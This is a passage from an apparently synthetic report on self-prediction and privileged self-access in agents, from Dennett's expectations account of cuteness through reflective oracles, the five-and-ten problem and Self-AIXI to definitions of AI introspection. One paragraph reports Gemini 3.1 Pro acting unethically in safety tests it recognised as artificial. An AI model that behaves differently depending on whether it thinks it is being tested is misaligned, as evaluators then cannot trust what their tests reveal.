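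Dennett starts from the fact that every organism must distinguish and anticipate the things that matter to it. He follows theories of *predictive processing*, in which the brain does this by continually predicting its input and correcting its model when the predictions fail. For example, people expect solid objects to have backs and cups to hold liquid. People also matter to themselves, so Dennett reasons that they should have good expectations about what they will do, think and expect next, and he says that they do.

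Dennett applies this to the cuteness of babies. Certain facial proportions set off urges to cuddle and protect. A person about to look into a crib expects to see a baby and to feel those urges. When she feels them, there is no prediction error, and her brain takes this as confirmation that the baby has the property it expected. On his view, finding the baby cute consists in this series of expectations and confirmations, and nothing further has to happen in her mind.

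Dennett models this on Hume's account of causation. When a ball hits a window, people think they see the ball cause the glass to break. Hume held that they have seen similar events so often that they expect the glass to break when the ball hits it, and they mistake this expectation for something in the world. Dennett found a possible modern example in the philosopher Ned Block, who had taken a test that flashed words to the left or right of a central point. Block said the words on the left looked blurry. Dennett asked whether Block had trouble with the words because they were blurry, or whether they seemed blurry because he noticed he was having trouble. Block could not tell by introspection. Dennett thinks the second explanation is much more likely, because people who process language mainly in the left hemisphere, as Block did, are slower with words shown on the left.

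The step from "should" to "do" is the weakest part of the argument. Forecasting one's own reaction is useful only if it changes a choice, and an urge to cuddle a baby usually produces the right behaviour without any forecast. One can also accept that people expect their own urges but deny that perceived cuteness is only expectation. Someone with a cat allergy expects to sneeze near a cat, and does, but she attributes the sneezing to a problem with her nose and doesn't see "sneeziness" as a property of the cat. Correctly expecting a reaction is therefore not enough to make it look like a property of the thing that triggered it.

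### Elevators and Mr Clapgras

Dennett contrasts our list of the things in the world with that of a bank of elevators. The elevators must distinguish many situations in order to work, and an engineer has to mention those situations to explain their behaviour, but the elevators cannot point to them or discuss them. Dennett says that without iterated expectations, cuteness would be like this for us. Facial proportions would still make people protective, but "subliminally", and nobody could report cuteness or use it to explain why they had picked up a baby.

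The carrying robot's noise circuit belongs on its elevator list, because nothing else in the robot represents the discrimination the circuit makes. The planner's stored probabilities begin to change this by letting the planner allow for the reaction in advance. They still fall short of what Dennett has in mind, because the planner can't explain its detour to anyone. His contrast combines two abilities, using a fact about one's reactions and reporting it. The movement experiments suggest that people can have the first without the second.

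Colours look like a problem for Dennett, because one doesn't seem to expect to behave in any particular way in front of navy blue. He answers with the imaginary Mr Clapgras, who wakes up with all his emotional reactions to colours inverted. His other abilities are intact, so he names and sorts colours as accurately as before. But food now looks so disgusting that he has to eat blindfolded. A fried egg doesn't make him smile, and his neighbour's lime green convertible no longer annoys him. He still calls shocking pink "shocking pink", but marvels at how badly the name fits. Dennett argues that Clapgras notices something is wrong, and could do so only if he had been expecting something else.

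Some of his distress can be explained without a self-model, since a creature lacking one would also refuse food that disgusted it. His puzzlement is better evidence of self-prediction, because not being annoyed by the convertible is not unpleasant in itself and is strange only compared with how he used to react. Even so, he might have remembered his old reaction after noticing its absence, without having predicted it beforehand. The story is also invented, so it can show only what we would say about such a man.

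The robot can make the same kind of discovery. If its register reads "calm", the planner predicts that the robot will drop its load on 10% of noisy trips. The chance of three drops in three noisy trips is then 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, so a planner that can check its own forecasts would have good evidence that the register or the stored number is wrong. The grip controller would open the grip just as often, but it has no forecast to compare with the drops.

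### Learning about a stimulus from one's own response

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whom Dennett counts as an ally, has proposed a different use for information about one's own reactions. He imagines a simple sea creature that wriggles towards some kinds of stimulation and away from others. Natural selection has fitted its responses to the stimuli, so a harmful chemical on one side produces a different wriggle from a nourishing one on the other. If the creature later evolves a need to represent what is happening to it, it can monitor the commands for its own response instead of analysing the stimulus afresh, because those commands already carry information about where the stimulus is and whether it is good or bad. Humphrey also proposes that the response eventually stops reaching the muscles and continues as activity inside the brain, which the animal still monitors.

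Humphrey's creature uses its command to interpret a sensation, not to predict one as the copied command does in the tickling experiments. It doesn't need a forecast, because it reads a response already under way. This makes the proposal less demanding than Dennett's, but it restricts what the creature can learn. Two stimuli that produce the same wriggle will seem identical to it. If the response is unreliable, the creature can also infer little from its absence. On a calm day, the robot's grip stays closed in a noisy workshop nine times out of ten, so a robot that judged noise by its grip would usually miss it.

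### Why monitor one's own reactions at all?

In *Qualia explained away*, a sympathetic commentary on Dennett, Baßler lists five questions that Dennett had left open: why we need to monitor our dispositions, how we do it, how the ability could have evolved in small steps, why we then mistake the dispositions for properties of other things, and why we are so attached to the result. He says it's obvious that an animal should keep track of how its body moves, but much less obvious that it should keep track of what it will think or expect next.

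Baßler's own answer begins with animals competing for scarce food, which benefit from predicting what their rivals will do. An animal can do this by adding a property to an object it already represents, for example by representing an apple as something that makes nearby animals approach and eat it. This is simpler than modelling each rival's beliefs and desires. Later the animals begin to communicate, and each gains from choosing which of its plans to reveal. This requires knowing what it is about to do, so it applies the same method to itself and concludes that it approaches apples because they are sweet. Monkeys may be at an intermediate stage. Baßler cites an experiment in which rhesus macaques could predict where a person would look for a hidden object if she had seen it being hidden. They also recognised when she lacked the right information, but could not use this to predict where she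 would look.

In his reply, *How our Belief in Qualia Evolved, and Why We Care so much*, Dennett (2015) agrees that these were gaps in his account and is inclined to adopt Baßler's answers. But he thinks that babies really are cute, whereas Baßler had described him as saying that people mistake their own dispositions for properties of babies. He considers cuteness an objective property that can be defined only by reference to a kind of observer, and he thinks baby dinosaurs probably had it before there was anyone to find them cute.

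Baßler calls his history a "just-so story", and communication cannot be the only reason to monitor oneself, because the robot gains from reading its register even when there is nobody to deceive. His story still bears on whether agents know themselves better than others do. If he is right, people learned to predict themselves with a method they had developed for predicting rivals. He adds that in predictive processing the mind is "a black box to itself" and has to infer its own properties as it infers those of anything else. A person might still predict herself better than an observer could, because she has more evidence about herself, but she would be using the same method.

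### Is the self just another thing to model?

Theorists of predictive processing disagree about whether an agent has to represent itself. Venter (2018), in *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing*, contrasts a conservative view with a radical one. On the conservative view, held by Jakob Hohwy and John Michael, the brain has access only to its sensory input and must infer the causes. The agent is one of those causes, so the brain needs a self-model that covers the body and also less visible causes such as character traits, biases and "reaction patterns". It builds this model much as it models other people. On the radical view, the whole embodied agent reduces its prediction errors by moving and sampling the world. The brain does not have to reconstruct the body as a distant object or represent the agent as one more item in the scene.

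Venter defends the radical view with the example of reaching for a mug in front of a mirror. She might see her arm reflected and wrongly take it for someone else's, but if she feels the reach from the inside, she can't be wrong about whose it is. She argues that the conservative view misses this difference because it puts the agent's body on the same side of the boundary as other people. She also says we have "privileged access" to this side of ourselves. In this report's terms, this is peculiar access, since her point is that nobody else can feel her arm that way.

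Her argument does not establish that the inside information is accurate. People who have lost an arm often feel it moving, and Blakemore and colleagues explain this by a forward model that still predicts movement when the brain sends a command. These people are wrong about the arm, even though they are right that the feeling is theirs. Hohwy and Michael can also accept that the brain receives signals only from its own body's muscles. These signals would give an explicit self-model more evidence to use, but would not make the model unnecessary.

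Whether self-prediction requires representing one's own dispositions may depend on the kind of prediction. Adjusting one's grip while lifting a mug could depend entirely on a loop between muscles and senses. Dennett's person at the crib door expects an urge before the baby is in view. Someone deciding whether to visit a friend's baby next month must consider how she would react in a situation that isn't affecting her body. It is hard to see how she could do this without representing her own dispositions in some form.

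### A self-description for other people

Dennett also suggests that this representation might be so simple largely for the benefit of *other people*. Many theorists think that the brain gives itself a simplified picture of its own workings, as a computer's desktop does for users who don't need to know about the circuits, but Dennett thinks this is only part of the explanation. He draws a comparison with Yélî Dnye, the language of Rossel Island in the Pacific, which has ninety distinct sounds and thousands of verb forms. The linguist Stephen Levinson suggests that it grew so complex because the island was isolated and few outsiders ever had to learn it. Contact with strangers removes such complications. Dennett speculates that the language in which we describe our minds has been simplified in the same way, because others need practical access to what is going on in them. He quotes Humphrey,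 who wrote in 1987 that our picture of our inner selves is the one that has "proved most suited to our needs as social beings".

If so, we should expect the picture to be a poor guide to mechanism. Pressure from listeners would favour descriptions they could understand and use, such as "I was angry", over descriptions of what the brain was doing. The picture could still be useful for prediction. Someone who knows only that dragging an icon to the bin deletes a file can predict what the computer will do, and someone who knows nothing about the causes of anger can make a good forecast by saying "I get angry when people interrupt me". Dennett's speculation also concerns the descriptions we can share, and the brain may hold self-models that never enter them. In the tickling experiments, a touch that came 100 milliseconds late tickled more, although the participants could not have said that it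 was late.

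## What an agent cannot predict about itself

People may have better self-models than they can put into words, but some limits on self-prediction would apply even to an agent that knew its own design perfectly. A complete self-model may be too large to store or too slow to run. A forecast can also influence the behaviour it predicts, making itself true or false. These difficulties have different causes, and an agent can avoid some of them with little effort, but discussions of self-reference often conflate them.

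### Fitting a self-model inside the agent

In *Embedded Agency*, an essay series about agents that are part of the world they reason about, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that a model of the world in every detail would have to include the agent in every detail. The self-model would then be as big as the whole agent, but it has to be stored in the agent's memory, which is itself part of the agent. For example, a robot with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If it sets aside 900 bits for a self-model, the model has only 2⁹⁰⁰ possible values, so each value must stand for 2¹⁰⁰ different states on average. One reader of the series objected that fractals contain exact smaller copies of themselves, and another replied that this works only for infinite sets.

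The count rules out a full record of the agent's present state, but not a full copy of its program. A *quine* is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. A typical quine consists of some stored text and an instruction to print that text twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks as stored text. It can therefore print a complete copy of itself without containing one.

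*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces quines, which are programs that print their own source code, and John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine to a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938. *Kleene's recursion theorem* guarantees that for every computable procedure *f* that always turns one program into another, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. If *f* turns each program *x* into a program that prints *x*, then *e* is a quine. With other choices of *f*, *e* can count the lines of its own code or search it for errors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies the theorem to AI systems, since a trained model and the code that runs it together form a finite string of bits.

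An agent can have its own code and still be unable to predict everything it will do. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) argues that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can hold a complete theory of itself, but that parts of its behaviour may remain unpredictable because no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. An agent may also need outside help to get its code. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* follows von Neumann in contrasting a description that an outside source supplies with one that a system obtains by inspecting itself, and holds that self-inspection cannot in general yield a full description. For example, the carrying robot's builders could store its circuit diagram in its memory, but the robot might never be able to work out the diagram by itself.

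An agent can make most useful self-predictions without a diagram or a full record. For example, the planner forecasts drops from one register setting and two stored numbers. This model omits nearly everything about the robot but still predicts the day's drop rate correctly, though it can't predict which of the noisy trips will end in a drop.

### The time a simulation takes

An agent that has its own code could try to predict its decision by running that code. But if its way of deciding includes running this simulation, the simulated agent will start a simulation of its own, and so on without end. The agent could leave that step out, but it would then be simulating a slightly different agent, and it would still have to go through the rest of the decision step by step, so it might as well make the decision directly.

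Lloyd argues in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) that no method can predict every decision while skipping some of the steps that lead to it. He considers "deciders", programs that answer yes or no, and gives them a time limit *T*. Suppose some method could predict every decider's answer in comfortably less than *T*. An engineer could then build a decider that uses the method to predict its own answer and gives the opposite one, all within the limit. The method would be wrong about this decider. So any method that is right about every decider must sometimes take longer than *T*. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes Lloyd's conclusion that a decider cannot know its decision in advance without "effectively simulating the entire decision-making process".

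His conclusion goes further than his proof, which shows only that any prediction method that works for every decider must be slow for some of them. Other deciders can be easy to predict, such as one that always answers no or a person who always orders the same lunch. The proof also doesn't rule out prediction by a faster computer. Aaronson notes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that the underlying theorem only rules out predicting programs of *n*² steps in significantly fewer than *n*² steps. An observer whose machine runs ten times as fast as the agent could do all the steps and still finish first, but the agent can't predict itself this way because it can't run faster than itself.

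### Forecasts that change behaviour

A prediction that guides behaviour can change whether it comes true. Let *p* be the predicted chance that an agent will do something, and let *f*(*p*) be the actual chance once the agent has that prediction. The prediction is correct only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a *fixed point* of *f*.

Suppose the carrying robot grips its load more tightly when it predicts a higher chance of a drop, so that the actual chance is 0.9 − 0.6*p*, where *p* is the predicted chance. If the planner predicts 0.9, the grip tightens and the chance falls to 0.36. If it then predicts 0.36, the grip loosens and the chance rises to 0.684. The prediction is correct only when *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5625. The planner can find this number by repeatedly replacing its forecast with the chance that results, because each replacement leaves an error 0.6 times as large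 as the last. If the grip responded so strongly that the chance fell by more than one point for each point added to the forecast, the corrections would overshoot and never settle.

An inaccurate forecast is more useful here than the accurate one. A planner that wrongly predicted that a drop was certain would grip so tightly that the robot dropped its load only 30% of the time, compared with 56% for the planner that predicted correctly. An agent that uses a forecast to prevent something may have to choose between accuracy and success, unless it can decide how hard to grip separately from how likely it thinks a drop is.

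A *contrarian* agent receives a yes-or-no prediction of whether it will act and then does the opposite, so the prediction is always wrong. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* (Wolpert, 2000) uses this idea to prove that "No physical computer is predictable to itself." A computer's output cannot be both a prediction and the opposite of that prediction. The theorem shows that the computer gets at least one question about its own output wrong, but it doesn't establish how many others the computer can answer.

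Some contrarians can be predicted correctly if the forecast is a probability. Suppose the agent acts whenever *p* is below one half and refrains whenever *p* is above it. The only possible fixed point is one half, and it exists only if the agent flips a fair coin there. Otherwise, every forecast is wrong. The robot with the adjustable grip has a fixed point because its chance of a drop changes smoothly with the forecast. Any unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal, where *f*(*p*) equals *p*. The contrarian's curve jumps over the diagonal at one half, and the coin flip adds a point on the diagonal there.

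A contrary agent must also learn a prediction before it can defy it. Aaronson points out that an observer can put her prediction in a sealed envelope, or send it encrypted and reveal the key afterwards. An agent can't hide its own forecasts from itself this way, but some of its parts may never receive them. The robot's original grip controller responds only to noise and the register. However contrary the planner is, its forecast of an 80% drop rate on jumpy days will stay accurate as long as it sends the robot through the workshop and doesn't adjust the grip.

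The problem with self-fulfilling forecasts is that more than one can be correct. Suppose a nervous speaker has a 90% chance of getting through a talk without notes if she expects to succeed, and a 10% chance if she expects to fail. Both 0.9 and 0.1 are fixed points, meaning that each forecast would be accurate if she believed it. If her chance rose smoothly from one to the other as her confidence grew, there would be at least one more fixed point in between. She cannot choose among these forecasts on accuracy, but she has a good practical reason to believe the highest, if she can.

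### Reflective oracles

The same problems arise between agents that predict each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that predicted each other perfectly, every pair of choices would lead to a contradiction, because the loser would have foreseen the loss and switched. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) presents a consistent way to give such programs access to predictions.

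In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that supplies answers a program may be unable to compute. A *reflective oracle* takes a program and a probability *p*, and answers whether the program will return 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the true probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

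A program can query an oracle about whether the program's own chance of returning 1 is above one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program's chance of returning 1 is exactly one half, the only case in which the rules permit the oracle to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow these rules for all programs that are certain, or all but certain, to stop with an output of 0 or 1.

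Randomising does not determine which self-fulfilling prediction comes true. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane and consult the oracle about each other could consistently both keep left, both keep right, or each flip a coin. These are the *Nash equilibria* of their game, the combinations of strategies in which neither driver could do better by changing alone. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium of such a game has a reflective oracle that produces it, so whether the drivers crash depends on which oracle they have.

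No real agent has an oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of approximations that get arbitrarily close to the right answers. The program cannot determine at any stage how close it is, so this is little help to a robot that has to act within a minute. For a finite set of programs that query the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times, Fallenstein and colleagues can get exact answers by turning the queries into an ordinary game and reading the oracle's answers from its equilibrium. The game for the self-contradicting program above has three players.

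The method does not extend to an agent that learns about the world by testing a wide range of hypotheses. A commenter on *World-models containing self-models*, an online post, considers an agent that runs every hypothesis up to *l* bits long for up to *t* steps. The agent needs about 2ˡ × *t* steps in total. If *l* is 20 and *t* is 1,000, that is about a billion steps, so a hypothesis about the agent itself would have a thousand steps to predict a computation a million times longer. Reflective oracles avoid this difficulty by giving a weak agent the action probabilities of a stronger one without the weak agent having to compute them. The commenter concludes that a bounded agent needs something else, a theory of how to predict large computations with little computing power. The post itself makes the more modest proposal that an agent can learn an approximate model of itself along with the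 rest of the world.

### The five-and-ten problem

Even perfect self-knowledge can lead an agent to choose badly. In the *five-and-ten problem*, which *Embedded Agency* describes, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and that of its simple world, and it searches for proofs about what each action would bring. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so brings more than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5.

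Let P be the statement that if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0. If a proof of P existed, the agent would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and standard logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By *Löb's theorem*, whenever one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P. So a proof of P does exist, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

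The agent has made no logical mistake. It takes the $5 because of what it has proved about the $10, and that conclusion is never contradicted because the agent doesn't take the $10. Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. They often estimate the value of an action by supposing that they take it, which means dividing by the probability of taking it. If an agent is certain that it won't take the action, it has to divide zero by zero.

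People don't seem to get stuck like this. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), part of the series, Demski suggests that people have absurd beliefs about actions they would never take. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would take the $5 only if she were blind. This belief does no harm because it concerns the worse option, whereas the agent in the problem has an equally absurd belief about the better one.

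One proposed remedy is for the agent to give every action a small probability. Garrabrant replies that the agent would then have to actually take each action occasionally, because its uncertainty would otherwise be unjustified, and that some actions, such as switching itself off, are irreversible. Another remedy, the *chicken rule*, requires an agent that proves it will take some action to do something else. This is meant to stop the agent from proving what it will do, so that the bad argument cannot start. Garrabrant warns that the rule may fail if the agent's search for proofs has gaps. The agent might miss "I take 5" but prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and use that to complete the bad argument.

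The carrying robot's planner does not have this difficulty, because it can evaluate both options without predicting which one it will choose. It uses information about the robot's reflex, and calculates the value of the workshop from the chance of a drop and the value of the detour from its length.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Some philosophers hold that people *should* leave their present choice out of their forecasts. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that probabilities for one's own options should play no part in a decision, and Isaac Levi defended a similar view. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that someone choosing among several options must regard each as a serious possibility. The strong thesis is that she should not assign probabilities to the individual options.

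Levi uses a betting example to argue that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options she is deciding between. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and is about to order. A friend offers to sell her a bet that pays £10 if she orders tea. Ann can accept the bet and order tea, so she gains at any price below £10. If the highest fair price for a bet measures how strongly someone believes a thing will happen, Ann must be certain that she will order tea. But then coffee is not a serious possibility for her, and by the weak thesis it is not one of her options. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, leaving nothing for principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that Ann should have such probabilities. He argues that they would be useless to her in deciding, but doesn't claim that having them would be incoherent.

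Włodek Rabinowicz's *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) criticises Spohn's and Levi's arguments. According to Levi, one objection is that Ann may be willing to bet on tea and order it without being willing to make the bet on its own. Levi answers that Ann controls both the bet and the order, so the bet never comes on its own. If she had no control over her order, she could bet on it like anyone else, but then she would not be deliberating. Levi seems right about what Ann would pay for the bet, but it is less clear that she therefore has no degree of belief about her order. A boxer who has agreed to lose should bet heavily against himself, and this reflects his control over the fight as much as his opinion about it. Levi says his argument assumes that betting rates and degrees of belief coincide.

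James Joyce and Alan Hájek take the other side. Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for probabilities about one's options. In one of his examples, quoted in Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019), a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could forecast a person's choice when she could not, since she usually has more evidence about it than they do.

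Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. A satnav has no current route while it recalculates, and a detective who has just found new evidence has no current opinion. They treat deliberation as the same kind of updating, so Ann has no settled view about her order while she is still making up her mind. They accept that the thesis is false if "degree of belief" is defined broadly enough, since Ann may still remember an estimate she made before lunch, so the dispute is partly about what the term means. While still undecided, Ann may judge that she will probably have tea, and over many such occasions she may be right as often as she expects. But she can't treat the estimate as evidence that settles the question, because it may change as she deliberates, and considering it may cause the change.

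These arguments apply only to the choice an agent is making now, so it can still predict its programmed responses and its later choices. A patient deciding whether to have an injection can predict that she will flinch at the needle, because she isn't choosing whether to flinch, and can ask the nurse to hold her arm. Ulysses predicted the orders he would give near the Sirens and guarded against them.

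### Planning by predicting one's own actions

An agent can use forecasts of its own later choices in place of a plan. The usual ideal of a planner is *AIXI*, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and searches all possible sequences of actions for the best. No real computer could run it. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search with self-prediction. Its agent, *Self-AIXI*, keeps one set of weighted hypotheses about its environment and another about its own way of acting. For each action it could take now, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate and updates its self-model on what it did, so its later predictions include the small improvements it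 has already made.

A planner that treats all its future actions as free choices can make serious mistakes. *World-models containing self-models* describes an action that gives a good reward but then forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the task. Suppose the action gives 5 points and blocks nine further steps, each of which would have given 1. The planner predicts 5 + 9 = 14 points, chooses the action over the 10 points it would get otherwise, and ends up with 5. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the planner's model covers only what happens *given* each action, and it already predicts correctly that doing nothing gives no points. The post's remedy is a second model that predicts the next state without assuming a free choice, and so learns that the agent will be stuck.

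*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms corrupts its actions. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in performance between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero over time if three conditions hold. The true environment must be among Self-AIXI's hypotheses about the world, its actual way of acting must be among its hypotheses about itself, and the agent must be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the last condition means that the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible play after any one action may be only slightly larger than its shortfall after the actions it actually takes. If the agent values a reward one step later at 0.9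 of a reward now, the limit is just under about 1.11 times. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition, apart from some exotic cases. In experiments with practical approximations of the two agents, the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in two.

Wyeth objects that the off-policy condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. In an example he credits to another researcher, an agent on an island can jump into the water and swim to a better island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the better island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it expects 1. A self-predicting agent that gives itself a 40% chance of swimming expects 0.4 from jumping, so it stays. It would have swum, since swimming is the better choice once it is in the water, but because it never jumps,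 it never gets the evidence that would correct its prediction. Wyeth proposed replacing the condition with an explicit assumption that the agent trusts itself, but has since marked his proof as broken.

The condition on self-hypotheses is easier to meet. Catt and colleagues had not shown that any suitable set of self-hypotheses contains Self-AIXI's own way of acting, but Wyeth and colleagues built one that does, using reflective oracles. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use one model to predict both the agent's actions and everything else. The agent can then treat its own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If two copies of such an agent play, each can reason that its copy will act as it does, and both cooperate.

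### Language models as self-predictors

Meulemans and colleagues compare their agents to systems built on large language models, which also predict actions and observations with a single model. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an online essay from 2026, proposes that such systems are best seen purely as predictors, with no separate goal that the predictions serve. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action in this sense, because when I believe I will do it, I do. A goal is something the predictor expects to happen and expects to depend on its actions. Being hydrated is a goal by this definition, but the sunrise is not, because it will happen anyway.

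The essay's main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes behaves unethically in safety tests that it has recognised as artificial. It did so about a quarter of the time even when it thought it was being evaluated. The essay argues that a model with stable preferences would not change its behaviour so much depending on how it interpreted the situation, whereas a predictor would continue the story in whatever way fits best. This explanation is reasonable, but the model might instead have preferences and see no harm in misbehaving where nothing is real. A model can also predict text well without representing the text as its own. The essay therefore bases its claim that such systems also come to model *themselves* on the further argument that they must anticipate what people expect of them.

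Defining actions as self-fulfilling beliefs also brings back the problem of multiple fixed points. Either "I grab the glass" or "I leave the glass" may come true if the system believes it, so accuracy alone cannot explain why it settles on one. The essay concedes that its definition of a goal has a related gap. An Olympic champion probably didn't expect a medal when she started training, so under that definition the medal was not yet a goal. The essay suggests that a lasting bias towards certain beliefs could serve as long-term goals, but acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out the mathematics.

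There is one anecdote about a language model trying to predict its own next action. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), six models ran for ten cycles at a time with a memory store and no task. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro tested whether it could predict itself. It predicted that it would start the next cycle by sending the operator a message about predictability in complex systems, but it started by reading its stored notes about itself. It then switched to predicting the type of action, internal reflection as opposed to outside contact, but the run ended before it could check.

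A single failed forecast is weak evidence of what language models can do. None of the obstacles in this section prevented this forecast from coming true, since the model could have made it true by sending the message.

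## The argument that a bounded agent has privileged access to itself

An agent that cannot predict everything about itself may still know some things about itself better than anyone else does. This is an old idea about people. In *Varieties of Privileged Access*, Alston (1971) described a common view that a person's knowledge of her own thoughts and feelings differs in kind from other people's knowledge of them and is superior to it. He added that the view varies with the sort of superiority its defenders have in mind.

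### Infallible, peculiar, privileged or just well informed

The strongest claim of privileged access is that people cannot be wrong about how they feel. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Armstrong et al. on inner sense*, formulate it as the necessary truth that anyone who sincerely says she is in a certain state of feeling, and understands her own words, is in that state. They then list counterexamples. A hypochondriac may wrongly complain of sore feet, and someone who dreads the return of her tinnitus may wrongly say that she hears ringing. Some blind people with brain damage deny that they are blind.

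*A Philosophical Explanation of First-Person Authority* separates infallibility from two other kinds of security. A belief is *indubitable* if there could be no rational grounds for doubting it, and *incorrigible* if nobody could show that it is mistaken. An incorrigible belief might still be false, because someone could be wrong about a passing itch even if nobody had the means to refute them. None of these standards suits the carrying robot, because its planner learns whether today is a jumpy or a calm day through a wire from the register, and that wire can fail.

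More modest accounts compare the agent with other people. Winokur's *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* (2022), for example, separates privileged from peculiar self-knowledge. An agent can have either without the other. Suppose the robot's wire is faulty and carries the right setting only 80% of the time. Nobody else has such a wire, so the robot's access is peculiar. But it isn't privileged, because someone who watches a single trip through the noisy workshop, and guesses "jumpy" if the load falls and "calm" if it doesn't, will be right 85% of the time.

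Suppose the wire works perfectly and an engineer clips a radio transmitter to the same register. She is now using the robot's own method, so the robot's access is no longer peculiar. If her reading takes ten steps of computation and the planner's takes one, the robot still does better when there is time for only one step.

Having more data about oneself is different again, because the robot loses that advantage as soon as the janitor gets the same log.

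Writers on AI do not always distinguish privileged access from peculiar access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged access as a way of knowing that outside observers lack, which is peculiar access. Its example is hunger, which a person can notice without watching her own behaviour, while others have to go by her face, her words or medical measurements.

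### Reliability at a fixed cost

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vague idea of superiority with a comparison of reliability and computation. It defines introspection as an AI system getting information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation.

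Let *r*(*m*) be the reliability of a method *m*, meaning the share of cases in which it gives the right answer, and let *c*(*m*) be its computational cost. An agent's method *a* gives it privileged access to a state if

*r*(*a*) > *r*(*t*) for every third-party method *t* with *c*(*t*) ≤ *c*(*a*).

To state the same condition in terms of a budget, let *R*self(*B*) be the best reliability the agent can reach within budget *B*, and *R*other(*B*) the best a third party can reach within the same budget. The agent has privileged access if *R*self(*B*) > *R*other(*B*) for some *B*. It doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, and its advantage may disappear at a larger budget.

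Song and colleagues distinguish computational cost from cost in general. If two systems run the same calculation, the one with less efficient hardware uses more resources, but their computational cost is the same.

They were replying to a looser proposal by Comşa and Shanahan. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* offers a "lightweight" definition, under which a language model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Comşa and Shanahan leave out privileged access because many philosophers and psychologists doubt that people have a special way of knowing their own minds.

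The lightweight definition excludes some reports. Comşa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its writing process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They concluded that the description imitated how human writers describe their work and had no causal link to the model's own processing.

Song and colleagues object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature. When she wakes, the experimenter shows her the thermometer and asks whether she has a fever, and she reads it and answers correctly. Her fever caused the reading, and the reading caused her answer, so she has introspected by the lightweight definition. But anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues raise the same objection about models that judge one of their own settings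 from text they have just written.

One could repair the lightweight definition by being stricter about the causal link. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes that the details of this link are crucial, since it is easy to imagine strange causal routes that shouldn't count. Even then, meeting the definition would only establish that a report has its source in the state it describes. That would help address the worry that a model is making things up, but not the question of whether an engineer would learn more by asking the model than by examining it herself.

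### Equal training as well as equal computation

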